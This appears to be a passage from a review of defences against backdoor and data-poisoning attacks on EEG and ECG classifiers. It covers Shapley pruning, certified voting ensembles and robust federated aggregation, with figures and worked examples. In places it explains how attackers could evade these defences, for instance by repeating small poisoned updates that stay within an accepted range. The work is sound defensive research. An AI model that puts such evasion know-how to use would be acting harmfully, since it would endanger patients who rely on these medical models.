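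Partial versions of the method show why it repeats the pruning. Removing the highest-scoring weights just once, without fine-tuning, cut attack success to 7–20% but also cut clean accuracy to 41–69%. Fine-tuning then restored much of the accuracy but also some of the backdoor, raising attack success to 25–39%. Only the full procedure kept attack success below 10% on every network.

The defence became less effective as the attacker poisoned more data. With the defence in place, the three attacks still succeeded against EEGNet 9% to 10% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 19% to 29% of the time at a rate of 20%. At the higher rate, EEGNet's clean accuracy also fell by 11 to 16 points.

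### What Shapley pruning needs to work

The defender must already have trials with the trigger, because the Shapley values and the stopping rule both depend on the attack success rate. A developer who has the training data and knows the trigger could instead search the data for it, delete the poisoned trials and train a new model. A hospital with only the finished model needs pruning more, but would first have to reconstruct the trigger, and Neural Cleanse, the usual method for this, works poorly when there are few classes.

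Some results are also hard to interpret. On the one-person dataset, the pruned ShallowConvNet has a clean accuracy of 68.5% and an attack success rate of 5.3%. If the two movements are equally common, the trigger has stopped working, and the success rate covers all trials outside the target class, the model would be right on about 95% of those trials but only 42% of the target-class trials. The low success rate might therefore partly reflect a model that has become less likely to predict the target class, with or without the trigger. Reporting accuracy for each class would show whether it does.

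The same paper reports identical attack success rates after pruning in two places, 6.89% for EEGNet and 5.26% for ShallowConvNet, but the rates before pruning differ. They are 91.72% and 95.03% in the main results, and 74.48% and 83.44% in a test of the pulse at a 10% poisoning rate. Li and colleagues also chose the number of regions and the stopping threshold by comparing final results, including the 6.89% for EEGNet, which may make the method look slightly better than it would on new data.

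The comparison with fine-pruning is less informative than it looks because fine-pruning's effect depends heavily on how much of the network the defender removes. In this study, it reduced accuracy on the two binary datasets to between 46% and 60%, close to chance, yet the attack still succeeded 40% to 58% of the time. In *Professor X*, by contrast, moderate pruning barely affected the attack. A fair comparison would adjust each method to lose the same amount of clean accuracy.

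No published test appears to have used Shapley pruning on *Professor X*. That attack has a different trigger for each class, so the defender would need examples of every trigger and might have to remove several overlapping backdoors from one small network. None of the three attacks in the study kept the correct labels or adapted to the defence. Abad and colleagues found the same omissions in most research on backdoor defences.

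### Separate models that vote

The defences described so far can all fail against a new trigger. A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that holds for any poison up to a certain amount. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions by vote. A poisoned sample can then corrupt only the model trained on its group.

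Levine and Feizi assign each sample to a group according to its own values, so a dishonest volunteer with 160 poisoned trials could corrupt every model. For biosignals, it makes sense to group recordings by contributor instead, which limits that volunteer to corrupting one model.

Suppose 15 models vote 11 to 4 that a trial is "left hand". An attacker who controls three of the groups can at most change three votes from left to right, making the result 8 to 7, still "left hand". A fourth changed vote would make it 7 to 8. The prediction therefore tolerates any three corrupted groups. In general, if class $c$ wins with $n_c$ votes, the number of groups it tolerates is

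$$\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor .$$

The term $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ equals 1 if a tie would go to the other class and 0 otherwise. In the example, $\rho$ is 3 either way.

The same rule applies to a trial with a trigger, but the developer must count the votes on the triggered trial itself. If the models vote 11 to 4 on it and the attacker controls at most three groups, the answer is the same as it would have been without the attacker's training data. A vote of 11 to 4 on the same trial without the trigger doesn't guarantee this, because adding the trigger may change the votes of clean models too.

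A guaranteed answer can still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out that voting protects against a backdoor only if the trigger would fail on models trained without poison. A strong pulse can mislead some clean EEG models, and voting does not guarantee protection against this.

Certification also requires the groups to be completely separate. Levine and Feizi fix the random settings of each training run and calculate standardisation constants separately for each group. The alignment step in EEG transfer learning meets this requirement because it processes each person's recordings separately. Starting all 15 models from the same downloaded network violates the requirement, because a backdoor in that network could affect every vote.

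### The cost of small groups

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which makes it less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

| Number of groups | Average images per group | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated by at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
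| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as fewer than half are correct |

Here a change means adding or removing one image, so altering an image counts as two changes. Nine changes are 0.018% of the training set. Easier tasks allow much smaller groups. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 95.9% with 1,200 groups, and at least half of the test images tolerated 448 changes.

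EEG is closer to the difficult case. Most of the EEG datasets described earlier cover 7 to 16 people, so 15 groups would mean about one person per group, and a model trained on one person often works poorly on another. Suppose each of 15 models is right 65% of the time on a two-class task and their errors are independent. The majority vote would be right on 89% of trials, but only 35% of trials would have the 11 correct votes needed to tolerate three corrupted groups. Real models would do worse, because many of them are likely to make errors on the same person if that person's brain is unusual.

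Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the maximum number of groups by dividing the size of the dataset by the amount of data one model needs to learn the task. If an EEG model needs recordings from ten people to work on a new person, 15 groups would need recordings from 150 people.

Computation is a smaller obstacle. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller groups. Training 16 of them on 1.28 million images took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large network. But prediction took six to eight times as long, which matters more for a portable monitor than for a hospital server.

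A variation in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each sample in several models. Wang and Feizi also mention a version that divides data by arrival time, which protects against poisoning that starts too late or ends too soon. It might suit a brain-computer interface that keeps learning from its user. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting is already close to the best possible defence when its learners need as little data as possible. Better guarantees for EEG would then have to come mainly from models that can learn from fewer people.

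If the attacker can change only labels, the defense loses almost no accuracy. Levine and Feizi let every model learn features from all the images without labels, then gave each model the labels from a separate group of images. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and at least half of the test images tolerated 392 changed labels. This could protect an ECG model against the label flipping described earlier, but not against a pulse or *Professor X*, because both alter the signals.

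### Combining updates from different hospitals

When a server in federated learning averages the updates, one extreme value can change the shared model considerably. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a calculation that limits this influence, such as the median. Suppose four honest hospitals send the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 for one parameter, and a malicious one sends 5.00. The average is 1.09, but the median is 0.12.

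Taking the median works best when honest hospitals send similar updates. A children's hospital might send 0.60 because its patients' hearts beat faster, and this update would also have little effect on the median. The shared model would then be less accurate for children, even if nobody attacked it. If the server accepts a wider range of updates to include such hospitals, an attacker can avoid detection by repeating a small change within that range every round.

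Bagley and colleagues therefore say that robust aggregation covers only part of the threat. It also doesn't protect against a malicious server. If the hospitals encrypt their updates so that the server sees only the total, the server can't calculate an ordinary median.

Research on defending brain-computer interfaces has concentrated on inputs altered at test time rather than on backdoors. Every earlier defence listed in *SAFE* (2026), a study of federated learning for these systems, targets such inputs. One of these defences, ABAT, adds adversarial examples to aligned EEG training data and improves accuracy on both ordinary and altered trials. Such training may not remove a backdoor, because the trigger still predicts the attacker's label in the poisoned data.

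Hospitals could also keep their models separate and combine the predictions by vote. The guarantee would then hold for up to a certain number of corrupted hospitals. This is more practical for ECG, where one hospital may have recordings from thousands of patients, than for EEG experiments with a dozen volunteers. But the vote would probably be close for a patient with a condition that only a few of the hospitals treat, and a single corrupted hospital might change the result.
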